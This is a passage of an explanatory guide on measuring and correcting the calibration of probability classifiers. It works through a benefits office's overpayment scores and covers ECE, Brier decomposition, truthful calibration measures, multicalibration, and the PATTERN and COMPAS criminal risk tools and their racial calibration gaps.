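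A common rule of thumb is to use at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. At the new base rate of 16.7%, the office would need about 1,200 randomly chosen claims to find 200 overpayments. The rule doesn't guarantee a precise result, though. In simulations of a model for blood clots, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that the 95% interval for the slope averaged 0.46 in width with 100 events and still averaged 0.33 with 200.

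Riley and colleagues prefer to choose the precision first and then calculate the sample size. For the COVID-19 model, an interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope required 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate. At that size, simulated curves differed by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients and reduced the spread only to 5 to 10 points. They advise making the curve precise, at a minimum, around the thresholds that matter for decisions. The office would therefore need to check many claims that score between 20% and 40%, even if the ends of the curve remain uncertain.

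Some studies replace the curve with the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and predicted numbers of events within groups and returns a p-value. Both papers by Van Calster and colleagues advise against it. The test may miss a serious error in a small study and detect a trivial one in a very large study. The p-value also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or by how much.

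### Bins, smooth curves and steps

The groups in the office's table are called bins, and the number of bins changes how the curve looks. Silva Filho and colleagues redrew the 1920 rain forecasts with fewer bins. With five bins instead of ten, the higher forecasts still came out about ten points too low, but with two bins most of the detail disappeared. If bins are too narrow, each contains too few cases to measure a frequency.

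A smooth curve avoids fixed bin boundaries. Loess, a common method, estimates the frequency of the outcome at each score from the cases with similar scores, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The analyst still has to choose how wide a range of scores to use. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues recommends a smoothed curve with intervals, partly because a bin can mix people with very different risks.

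Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Suppose 36 of 100 claims scored around 0.40 contain an overpayment, but only 30 of the 100 scored around 0.45 do. The method merges the two groups and gives both a frequency of 33%. It keeps merging until no group has a lower frequency than the one before it. This produces a stepped curve whose steps depend on the data instead of on the analyst's choice of bins. But the method fits the steps to the same outcomes used to measure the error, so noise can look like miscalibration, as it can with bins.

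### ECE and the Brier score

To summarize the curve in one number, many machine learning papers use the expected calibration error, ECE. It averages the gaps between score and observed share, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

0.60 × 0.03 + 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.18 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.067

On average, the classifier's scores are 6.7 percentage points from the observed frequency. Each group is weighted by how common its scores are, regardless of whether the error affects a decision. The lowest group contributes more than a quarter of the office's ECE, although its scores are so far below the threshold that a 3-point error changes no decisions. The 20-point gap in the top group contributes less than a tenth.

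The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, combines calibration with how well the scores separate the claims. For claims in groups it has three parts:

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

For each group k, wₖ is its share of all claims, pₖ its mean score and oₖ its observed share of overpayments. The base rate is ō, here 0.1674. The formula is exact only if every claim in a group has the same score, so the calculation below treats each claim as scored at its group's mean:

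0.0072 − 0.0297 + 0.1394 = 0.1169

The calibration part, 0.0072, is the average squared gap between the score and the observed frequency in each group. The resolution part, 0.0297, measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate. It is subtracted from the Brier score because a classifier is more useful when it separates cases into groups with different frequencies. The last part, 0.1394, is the variance of the outcome, which no classifier can change.

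If the office replaced each score with its group's observed share, the calibration part would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.1096. The constant model would also have a calibration part of zero, but its Brier score would be 0.1394 because it has no resolution. The miscalibrated classifier has a better Brier score than the constant model.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. The constant model scores 0.25 when half of all cases have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by measuring the proportional improvement over the constant model, so 0 is no better than the constant model and 1 is perfect. The office's scaled score is 1 − 0.1169/0.1394, or 0.16.

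### Why binned ECE misleads

A binned ECE depends on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. After the office shifts its log-odds by 0.58, the ECE across its five groups is about 0.015. If the analyst puts all 10,000 claims in one bin, the ECE is zero, even though claims that score 83.5% contain overpayments only 70% of the time.

Using more bins biases ECE upward. In a bin of 50 claims with a true rate of 20%, the observed share differs from 20% by about 4.5 points on average, by chance. ECE counts every such gap as an error, in either direction. A perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of about 0.006 with the office's five groups and 10,000 claims, and about 0.018 with 1,000 claims divided in the same proportions. The office's 0.067 is far too large to be noise, but an ECE of 0.02 from 1,000 claims would not be evidence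 of miscalibration.

Many published figures also cover only the top class, the category with the highest probability. This is common for image classifiers with hundreds of categories. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that calibration for the top class alone is a much weaker requirement than calibration for every class. A top-class figure can mislead even with two categories. When a claim scores 0.08, the top class is "no overpayment", with a probability of 92%, and it is correct 95% of the time. When a claim scores 0.90, the top class is "overpayment", and it is correct only 70% of the time.

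A top-class ECE puts these two groups in the same bin, for predictions with at least 90% confidence. Together they have an average confidence of 91.9% and are correct 93.8% of the time, so the classifier appears slightly underconfident. The top-class ECE also combines the claims scored at 0.30 and 0.70, because the top class has a probability of 70% in both cases. The résultant error is 0.029, less than half the ordinary ECE, and it hides the classifier's overprediction of overpayments everywhere.

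### Upper and lower estimates of the error

When a classifier can give any score, few claims get exactly the same score, so the office has to estimate the frequency at each score from claims with similar scores. This works only if frequencies change gradually. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, cite a proof that even a continuous curve can be too irregular for any estimator to work, however much data there is. They therefore look for conditions under which a finite sample can guarantee that the error is below some limit.

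One such condition is a cap on how much the curve rises and falls in total. This is reasonable if higher scores always mean a higher chance of the outcome, because the curve then never falls and rises by at most 1. The alternative is to add a little random noise to every score before anyone uses it. The noise blends neighbouring scores, so the new curve is smooth even if the old one wasn't. In tests on film reviews, spam and images, noise of about 0.016 hardly affected the AUC.

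Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify estimate that these guarantees take about 10 million cases to bound the error to within 0.01 or 0.02, and a benefits office won't have that many. The random noise would also be hard to defend to a claimant whose score it pushed from 24.5% to over 25%. Binned ECE came close to the true error with far fewer cases on three of the four artificial curves that Ciosek and colleagues tried, but on the fourth it stayed wrong however many cases they added.

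*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error by measuring the improvement from recalibration. Calibration error equals the improvement that the best possible recalibration would bring. In the Brier calculation, for example, replacing the office's scores with the observed shares lowered the Brier score by 0.0072, exactly the calibration part. An analyst can therefore fit a recalibration on four fifths of the claims, measure the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until every claim has been used for testing. The estimate is too low on average because an imperfect recalibration brings a smaller improvement than the best possible one.

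Earlier versions of this method could measure squared gaps but not the absolute gaps in ECE. V-ECE measures absolute gaps by using the recalibration only to decide whether each test claim's score is too high or too low. A claim contributes its score minus its outcome if the score is too high, and its outcome minus its score if it is too low. The estimate is the average over all test claims. Any sensible recalibration would lower all of the office's scores, so the estimate would be the mean score minus the base rate, 0.234 − 0.167 = 0.067. Because only the direction of each correction matters, even a crude recalibration can work well.

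Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-category classifiers. No one knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so they fitted a separate model to each classifier's calibration curve, treated the fitted curve as the truth and drew new outcomes from it. Most methods that fitted the curve and measured the error on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value for absolute gaps but only 37% for squared gaps.

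For an office with two categories, V-ECE offers a modest practical gain. ECE with 15 bins of equal size was about as accurate as the standard version of V-ECE for absolute gaps, and methods that reused the same cases were better at ranking several models by their error. Most of the classifiers were also already well calibrated, so the test is less informative about poorly calibrated ones. With three or more categories, V-ECE was clearly the most accurate method. Its other advantage is that it tends to err in a known direction, usually giving an estimate that is too low. An auditor can therefore use it to demonstrate miscalibration, but a developer who wants to certify good calibration needs an upper bound.

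### Measures that reward honest scores

ECE can also reward dishonest forecasts, which matters if a classifier's developers know that a low figure will win them a contract. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every case, all of them between 1/3 and 2/3. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, each number appears only once. The observed frequency at that number is then either 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero in a large sample. Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the honest forecaster's cases are spread over many bins and each bin adds some noise.

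Hartline and colleagues call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration alone, so it remains at 0.1096 for the office even when every group's score is right. Hartline and colleagues prove that another measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, is truthful and also approaches zero for a calibrated classifier as the sample grows.

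To calculate the error, an analyst picks a cut-off between 0 and 1 and splits the claims into those that score below it and those that score above it. In each group, the analyst subtracts the number of overpayments from the sum of the scores and squares the result. The analyst then adds the two squares and divides by the square of the total number of claims to get the error for that cut-off. The final figure is the average error over all possible cut-offs.

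With a cut-off of 0.40, the office's scores predict 1,080 overpayments below it and 1,260 above it. Inspectors found 740 and 934. The excesses are 340 and 326, so the error is

(340² + 326²) / 10,000² = 0.0022

Averaged over all cut-offs, the error is 0.0031. If the scores matched the true rates in the five groups, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.000011. This chance component depends on the true probabilities and not on the classifier's scores. The measure is therefore truthful, because scores that differ from the true probabilities can only add bias.

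However, the incentive for honesty is small. A constant score equal to the base rate would have an expected error of about 0.000014, only slightly worse than the honest scores. A truthful calibration measure stops a useless classifier from beating an honest one but doesn't show how much more useful the honest one is. The raw error is also hard for a director to interpret, while "6.7 points too high on average" is much easier to understand.

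In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to classifiers with many categories. They keep the bins but add up the differences between prediction and outcome in each one, square each bin's total and divide the sum of these squares by the square of the number of cases. They compared successive versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and 2,000 bins. With the usual top-class error, the better predictors looked better calibrated at one setting and worse at the other. With the truthful errors, the versions ranked in much the same order at both settings.

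For the top class alone, they had to add a small penalty for wrong labels, because otherwise a classifier could lower its error by changing which category it ranked first.

### Which figures to report

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, identifies 82 major measures. For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues (2024) recommend a core set of four: the AUC, a smoothed calibration curve, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores for cases with and without the outcome. An agency can begin with the same set and add others for particular purposes.

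| Purpose | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether staff can read scores as probabilities | Calibration curve with intervals and a histogram |
| Checking a threshold | Observed frequency near the threshold, and net benefit |
| Testing with few known outcomes | O/E and slope, with intervals |
| Comparing classifiers on the same cases | Brier score or log loss, with the AUC and both curves |
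| Summarizing the size of the error | ECE with its binning method, or V-ECE |
| Judging suppliers who know the test in advance | A truthful calibration error, with the Brier score |

Log loss, like the Brier score, rewards both calibration and separation, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A comparison that reports calibration error should also report one of these two scores. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) shows that without such a score, trivial adjustments can appear to match the state of the art, even when accuracy is also reported. The comparison must use the same cases for every classifier, since a different base rate or mix of people can change all of these figures.

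When developers test a model on cases from the population it was built on, the average score will normally match the base rate, so the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) reveals little. The calibration slope is more useful because it can expose overfitting. When the model moves to a new office or hospital, O/E becomes important, and the full calibration curve is worth the effort of collecting enough outcomes to draw it.

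Accuracy is a poor guide to whether recalibration has worked. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal and its Brier score improved. At the 10% threshold, the model found more malignant tumours but also flagged more benign ones, and its accuracy fell. Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a malignant tumour and flagging a benign one, but using a 10% threshold implies that the miss is nine times as bad.

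## Checking calibration group by group

A calibration curve pools everyone with the same score, so an error for one group can cancel an error for another. The benefits office's four-score classifier was perfectly calibrated on its 10,000 claims. Suppose an analyst separates employees' claims from those of the self-employed.

| Score | Employees | Share with an overpayment | Self-employed | Share with an overpayment |
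|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 4% | 1,000 | 11% |
| 10% | 1,200 | 6% | 300 | 26% |
| 30% | 600 | 20% | 400 | 45% |
| 40% | 300 | 30% | 200 | 55% |

At every score, the classifier overestimates the risk for employees and underestimates it for the self-employed. Among claims scored at 30%, 20% of employees (120 of 600) and 45% of self-employed people (180 of 400) had an overpayment, so the overall rate was exactly 30%.

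These errors change which claimants the office checks. With a threshold of 25%, it checks the 600 employees who score 30%, but only 20% of them have an overpayment, so the office loses 12,000. It does not check the 300 self-employed claimants who score 10%, but 26% of them have an overpayment, so it misses a gain of 1,200.

### Separate curves and a regression

The most direct check is to draw one curve per group on the same axes, with intervals. Here the employees' curve would lie below the diagonal and the self-employed curve above it.

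An analyst can also take the logistic regression used for the calibration slope and add the group to it:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × s + c × G + d × (G × s)

Here s is the log-odds of the score, and G is 1 for the self-employed and 0 for employees. If a score means the same thing for both groups, c and d are zero. If only d is zero, the groups' odds differ by the same factor at every score. If d is not zero, that factor varies with the score. In the office's data, the self-employed have about three times an employee's odds of an overpayment at scores of 5%, 30% and 40%, and more than five times at 10%.

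The regression uses all the scores at once, so it can detect an average gap with fewer cases than two precise curves would need. But it compares the groups only with each other, so c and d could be zero even if the scores were far too high for everyone. The analyst still needs the curves to detect that kind of error.

### PATTERN in American federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to assess how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. The department's tool, PATTERN, adds up points for age, criminal record, misconduct in prison, completed courses and other items. Men and women each have two scales, one for any reoffending (the general tool) and one for violent reoffending (the violent tool).

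On the general tool, a man aged 28 gets 28 points for his age and might get 24 for his criminal record. If he has finished high school and needs no drug treatment, he loses 8 points and ends with 44, which is medium risk (40 to 54). He would move to low risk either by completing two courses, which would lower his score to 38, or by turning 30, which would lower it to 37.

The category affects how soon he can leave. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days they take part in the scheme. Those who remain at minimum or low risk on both tools earn 15, which adds up to about two more months of credit a year. People at medium or high risk must also petition the warden to use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in January 2026. A rule due to take effect on 30 September 2026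 lets prisoners earn credits from the start of their term, the National Herald reported in *US expands prison time credits, opening door to earlier release for thousands*. Officials also used the tool to help decide who could leave prison early during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Cyphert (2020) describes in *Reprogramming Recidivism*.

PATTERN gives scores in points, so a total of 44 doesn't mean a 44% chance of reoffending, and an auditor can't compare the totals with the diagonal of a calibration curve. The auditor can still check whether people with the same total reoffend at the same rate in every group.

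The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, did this in its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024). The review covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019. PATTERN came into use only in January 2020, so the reviewers used older records to calculate the points each person would have had. They counted any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years as general reoffending, leaving out most traffic offences.

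PATTERN ranked these people fairly well, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776 at their last assessment before release. But the regression on points and race showed large gaps between racial groups. On the general tool, Black men reoffended 6.6 percentage points less often than white men with the same score, Hispanic men 4.3 percentage points less often, and Native American men 12.5 percentage points more often. Among women with the same score, Black women reoffended 7.9 percentage points less often than white women, and Native American women 11.1 percentage points more often.

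On the tool for violent offences, the gap for Black men had the opposite sign. They were arrested for violent offences at a rate 4.9 percentage points higher than white men with the same score. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every Black man's score on both tools would therefore reduce the error on the other tool but increase it on this one.

The review's counts also show how often men in each category of the general tool reoffended:

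| Category | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low risk reoffended about as often as Black men rated medium risk. Yet the Native American men could earn 15 days of credit if the tool for predicting violent reoffending also rated them low risk, while the Black men could earn only 10.

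The National Institute of Justice reports that the overprediction for Black men "continued to worsen" compared with earlier reviews. For Black women, it grew from 6.9 points among people released in fiscal 2018 to 7.9 a year later, while for Hispanic men it shrank from about 6 points to 4.3. Changes in how often police arrest each group may explain part of these trends, but they can't explain all of the gap for Black women, because it was already present in the data used to build the tool.

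### Attempts to correct PATTERN

In 2022 the Justice Department moved the boundaries between the risk categories, which reduced the racial differences in who was rated medium or high risk. But new boundaries can't change how often people with 44 points reoffend. The department also hopes to replace rearrests with reconvictions as the outcome, though in 2024 it did not know when it would have the data. Reconviction is also a proxy, and using it would introduce any bias in the decisions of prosecutors and courts.

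The law calls for a review every year. But in January 2026, GAO still described the August 2024 review as the most recent, and the Bureau of Prisons' public list of reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, includes none since. Justice Department officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution to the racial gaps.

In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, PATTERN's reviewers Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) tested one possible solution, refitting the points with a penalty for differences between the groups' calibration curves. They also required that a worse criminal record never lower a person's predicted risk and that taking part in programmes never raise it, because a model optimized only for equal calibration might reward the wrong behaviour. The new points brought the groups' curves closer together, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77.

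That is a small sacrifice, although the slides don't include the size of the remaining gaps. Hester and colleagues add that a model forced to be perfectly calibrated would give everyone the same score. This doesn't fit their own definition of calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. If everyone had the same score, the reoffending rate at that score would be 50% for the Black men and 43% for the white men.

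### The COMPAS dispute

PATTERN's reviewers focus on whether equal points mean equal risk. Critics of COMPAS, the risk tool used in Florida, compared its error rates for Black and white defendants. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica checked whether people arrested in Broward County were rearrested within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. COMPAS therefore overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants.

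Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) used a regression on score and race, like the one in the PATTERN reviews, and found no evidence that race changed what a COMPAS score predicted.

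ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct numbers, but they compared different measures. ProPublica compared false positive rates (FPR), the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend, and false negative rates (FNR), the share not flagged among those who do. Northpointe compared positive predictive values (PPV), the share who reoffend among those flagged. The base rates of reoffending in Broward County were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ, these measures can't all be equal across the two groups.

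### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains the conflict with a formula derived from the definitions. The derivation starts with n people who have a base rate of b.

1. Of the nb people who reoffend, the tool flags nb × (1 − FNR). These are the true positives.
2. For each true positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
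3. Dividing the false positives by the n(1 − b) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The n cancels, which leaves

FPR = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone who reoffends.

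PATTERN's figures for men on the general tool fit the formula. Treat medium and high risk as flagged. White men had a base rate of 0.432, a PPV of 0.72 and an FNR of 0.37:

0.432/0.568 × 0.28/0.72 × 0.63 = 0.19

This matches the rate in the review. For Black men the review gives a false positive rate of 0.41, more than twice as high. Their base rate was 0.50, their PPV 0.66 and their FNR 0.23. If their PPV had also been 0.72, their false positive rate would still have been

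0.50/0.50 × 0.28/0.72 × 0.77 = 0.30

So about half of the gap between 0.19 and 0.41 would remain, partly because of the higher base rate and partly because the tool misses fewer of the Black men who reoffend.

The impossibility result doesn't make the other half unavoidable. The flagged men of both races were split almost evenly between medium and high risk, but the Black men reoffended less often in each category. This is the overprediction the regression showed, and assigning points better could reduce it.

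Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

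bx + (1 − b)y = b, which gives y = [b/(1 − b)] × (1 − x)

The equation is y = 0.76 × (1 − x) with the white men's base rate and y = 1 − x with the Black men's. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the tool predicts every case perfectly. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions are compatible only when the base rates are equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that scores can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

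When base rates differ between groups, an agency therefore has to decide which measure matters for its decision. If it acts on a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is, it needs scores that are calibrated in each group. Otherwise, it unintentionally applies a different threshold to each group. The false positive rates are still useful because they show which group bears more of the needless harm. A difference in these rates doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong, but the base rates are also open to question because both COMPAS and PATTERN measure them by arrests.

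### Multicalibration

Checking employees and the self-employed separately could still miss an error among, for example, self-employed people with new claims. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups that may overlap. The paper presents this as a compromise between calibrating for a few broad groups and the unattainable goal of giving each individual the right probability.

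Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, express the condition in a form close to this:

|E[h(X) × g(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α

Here h(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and g(f(X)) is 1 if the score is in a chosen range and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by both leaves only the group's members with scores in that range, who form one cell. E is the average over all cases. For every group and every range, the outcomes in the cell may differ from the scores by at most a small tolerance, α.

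A basic algorithm corrects the scores one cell at a time:

1. List the groups and divide the scores into ranges.
2. In each cell, compare the average score with the observed frequency.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of everyone in that cell to remove the difference.
4. Go back to step 2, because the shift may have upset the calibration of an overlapping group.
5. Stop when every cell is within the tolerance.

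At the office, the first corrections would lower the 600 employees' scores from 30% to 20% and raise the 400 self-employed claimants' scores from 30% to 45%. If 150 of these 400 have new claims, and 90 of the 150 (60%) contain an overpayment, the algorithm then raises those 150 scores to 60%. The other 250 self-employed claimants still score 45%, but only 90 of them (36%) have an overpayment, so the algorithm lowers their scores to 36%. Each correction lowers the squared error, as in Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling two models, so the corrections must eventually stop.

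Listing the groups in advance is often impractical. MCGrad, which Meta uses, needs only a list of inputs, such as age and country. It fits a series of small decision trees to the original model's errors, with the original score as an additional input, so the trees can find combinations of inputs and scores where the model is wrong. The corrected scores become the input for another round, and the process stops when another round wouldn't improve predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, MCGrad keeps the original scores.

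Tax and colleagues report that hundreds of Meta's models use the method. In live tests it did significantly better than Platt scaling, which fits a single logistic correction to all scores, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it reduced expected calibration error for 86% and log loss for 89%. These results come from large-scale real use, but Meta makes over a million predictions a second and observes far more outcomes than a benefits office or prison service ever will.

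Simpler methods are sometimes enough. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. In a test from *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), which used US census data about who has a laptop, isotonic regression reduced the measured multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, even though it ignores groups. A correction that used the other inputs through boosted trees reduced it only to 0.042. The office should therefore correct its overall curve first and then check which group errors remain.

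### How many cases each group needs

Dividing cases into groups soon leaves too few in each. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 combinations, and splitting each into ten score ranges gives 320 cells. A random sample of 10,000 claims would put about 31 in each cell on average, and far fewer in many of them. If the classifier were perfectly calibrated and the office tested every cell at the usual 5% level, about 16 would appear miscalibrated by chance. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as experiments in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) confirm, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

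An analyst has to separate the size of an error from the strength of the evidence for it. Tax and colleagues measure both. They find the range of scores over which the total difference between outcomes and scores is largest, then divide that total by the number of cases in the group to get the size of the error. To get the strength of the evidence, they divide the size of the error by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. This second number averages about 1.6 for a perfectly calibrated model.

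The scores of the office's 1,900 self-employed claimants add up to 280 expected overpayments, but the inspectors found 478. The excess is 10.4 percentage points, and the measure of evidence is 13.8, far too high to be due to chance. With the same rates but only 190 claimants, the excess would still be 10.4 points, but the measure of evidence would fall to about 4.4. With 19 claimants, it would be about 1.4, no higher than a perfectly calibrated classifier would typically produce.

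MCGrad has a further safeguard for cells with very low or very high scores, where one outcome is rare. It weights each case by f(1 − f), where f is the score, and doesn't create a cell whose total weight is too small. By this measure, 1,000 claims that score 1% carry about as much information as 40 claims that score 50%.

The PATTERN review includes too few cases to estimate performance reliably for some groups. Only one of its 96 Asian women was rearrested for a violent offence, so the group's AUC of 0.716 depends entirely on where she ranked among the other 95. The 95% interval of 0.618 to 0.813 is misleadingly narrow because it can't reflect how another woman who reoffended would have scored. The National Institute of Justice warns readers to treat these results with caution.

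A small sample can also hide a real problem. On the general tool, Asian women reoffended an estimated 9.9 percentage points less often than white women with the same score. The gap for Black women was smaller, at 7.9 percentage points, but it was the only one of the two that was statistically significant. An auditor who listed only significant gaps would leave out the larger one. It is better to report every group's estimate with its interval and number of cases.

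The office can also gather more data. To measure a rate of about 30% to within five percentage points, it needs around 320 checked claims at that score. If a group makes up 2% of claimants, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 200 of its members across all scores. The office could check more of the group's claims near the threshold, or combine several years if the rates have been stable. If it still has too few, it can report only the group's ratio of observed to expected outcomes instead of a full curve.

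### When calibrated scores are unfair

Scores can be calibrated for every group an auditor checks and still be unfair. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants. It scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If white and minority residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated for both groups. But the bank will turn down reliable minority applicants who live where defaults are common.

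The benefits office could do the same without ill intent. About 25.2% of its 1,900 self-employed claimants have an overpayment, so it could give them all that score and remain perfectly calibrated for the group. All of them would then be above the threshold, so inspectors would also check the 1,000 claimants whom the original classifier scored at 5%, and 890 of those checks would be unnecessary.

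Multicalibration partly addresses this problem. According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), it protects against stereotyping because scores have to reflect differences within groups as well as between them. If the groups the office checks included self-employed people with steady earnings, a single score for all the self-employed would fail. But the check covers only groups that the office thinks to include and has the data to identify. A simpler warning sign is an AUC near 0.5 within a group. For the self-employed it would be exactly 0.5, because they all get the same score.

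Some critics would go further and equalize the false positive rates by using a different threshold for each group. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that multicalibrated scores make this fairly easy, because for a variety of fairness requirements the best rule needs just one adjustment per group, even when groups overlap. An agency can then calibrate its scores and limit unequal error rates in separate steps, and having accurate scores does not commit it to one threshold for everyone.

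Corbett-Davies and Goel object that separate thresholds hold people with the same risk to different standards. In PATTERN's data, if only the high-risk category counted as flagged for Black men, their false positive rate would fall from 0.41 to 0.15, below the white men's 0.19. But the tool would miss 55% of those who reoffended, up from 23%. Black men at medium risk, 55% of whom reoffended, would earn credits at the same rate as white men at low risk, 32% of whom did. The proofs don't settle whether this is acceptable, which depends on how much harm comes from releasing someone a few months early compared with keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended.

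Corbett-Davies and Goel also reject the opposite rule, that a fair score must ignore group membership. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a scale that ignores sex overstates women's risk. PATTERN avoids this by using separate scales for women and men. Separate scales by race could also make equal totals mean equal risk across races, but two men with identical records would then get different totals because of their race.

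## Stating how uncertain a single prediction is

Suppose the classifier gives the claimant whose earnings vary a 30% chance of an overpayment. The inspector sees the same score whether the office has seen 3,000 past claims much like hers or only three. If 900 of the 3,000 had an overpayment, the true share among such claims is almost certainly between 28% and 32%. If one of the three did, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%, and the classifier's 30% comes mainly from patterns in claims less like hers.

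A calibration curve doesn't show whether a score is less reliable for rare kinds of claim than for common ones. Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 claims a 30% chance of containing an overpayment, and 990 of the claims come from ordinary employees and ten from foster carers who also run a business. If 297 of the employees' claims contain an overpayment, the observed share is 29.7% when none of the carers' claims do and 30.7% when all ten do. The curve is nearly the same in both cases, although the score is badly wrong for the carers in each.

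The interval around a calibration curve has the same limitation. Riley and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on individual risk estimates, give the example of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. For every patient with a predicted risk of 80%, the interval is 78% to 100%, however unusual her other characteristics.

A more individual measure is the number of similar cases that would leave the same uncertainty. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* reports on this idea, which Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues published in 2025. The share observed in n similar cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so a prediction p with variance v has an effective sample size of

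n = p(1 − p)/v

If the claimant's 30% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, it is as precise as a rate observed in (0.3 × 0.7)/0.05² = 84 similar claims. With a standard error of 15 points, it is as precise as a rate observed in about nine. By a rough calculation, the heart-attack patient's predicted risk of 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%, was as precise as a rate observed in about 11 similar patients, though the model was trained on 500.

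### Refitting, Bayesian models and ensembles

The formula needs the variance of one person's prediction, and the usual way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled data:

1. Draw claims at random from the training data, returning each one before drawing the next, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Build the classifier again from this sample, including any choice of inputs.
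3. Score the claimant with the new classifier.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of her scores.

The range shows how much her score depends on which claims happened to be in the training data. The method works for any type of model, though Riley and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of computing for large ones. The range doesn't reflect errors that all the refits share, such as those caused by overpayments that inspectors failed to record, so it can be narrow and still be wrong.

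A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights of its inputs and updates that distribution with the training data. Each plausible set of weights gives the claimant a score, which produces a distribution of scores. A 95% interval from this distribution has a 95% probability of containing the true rate for people with her inputs, but only if the type of model and the starting assumptions are right. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model by Fanconi and colleagues that predicts which cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. When a patient's interval included the 20% threshold, Fanconi and colleagues suggested getting more information before classifying the patient. The predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

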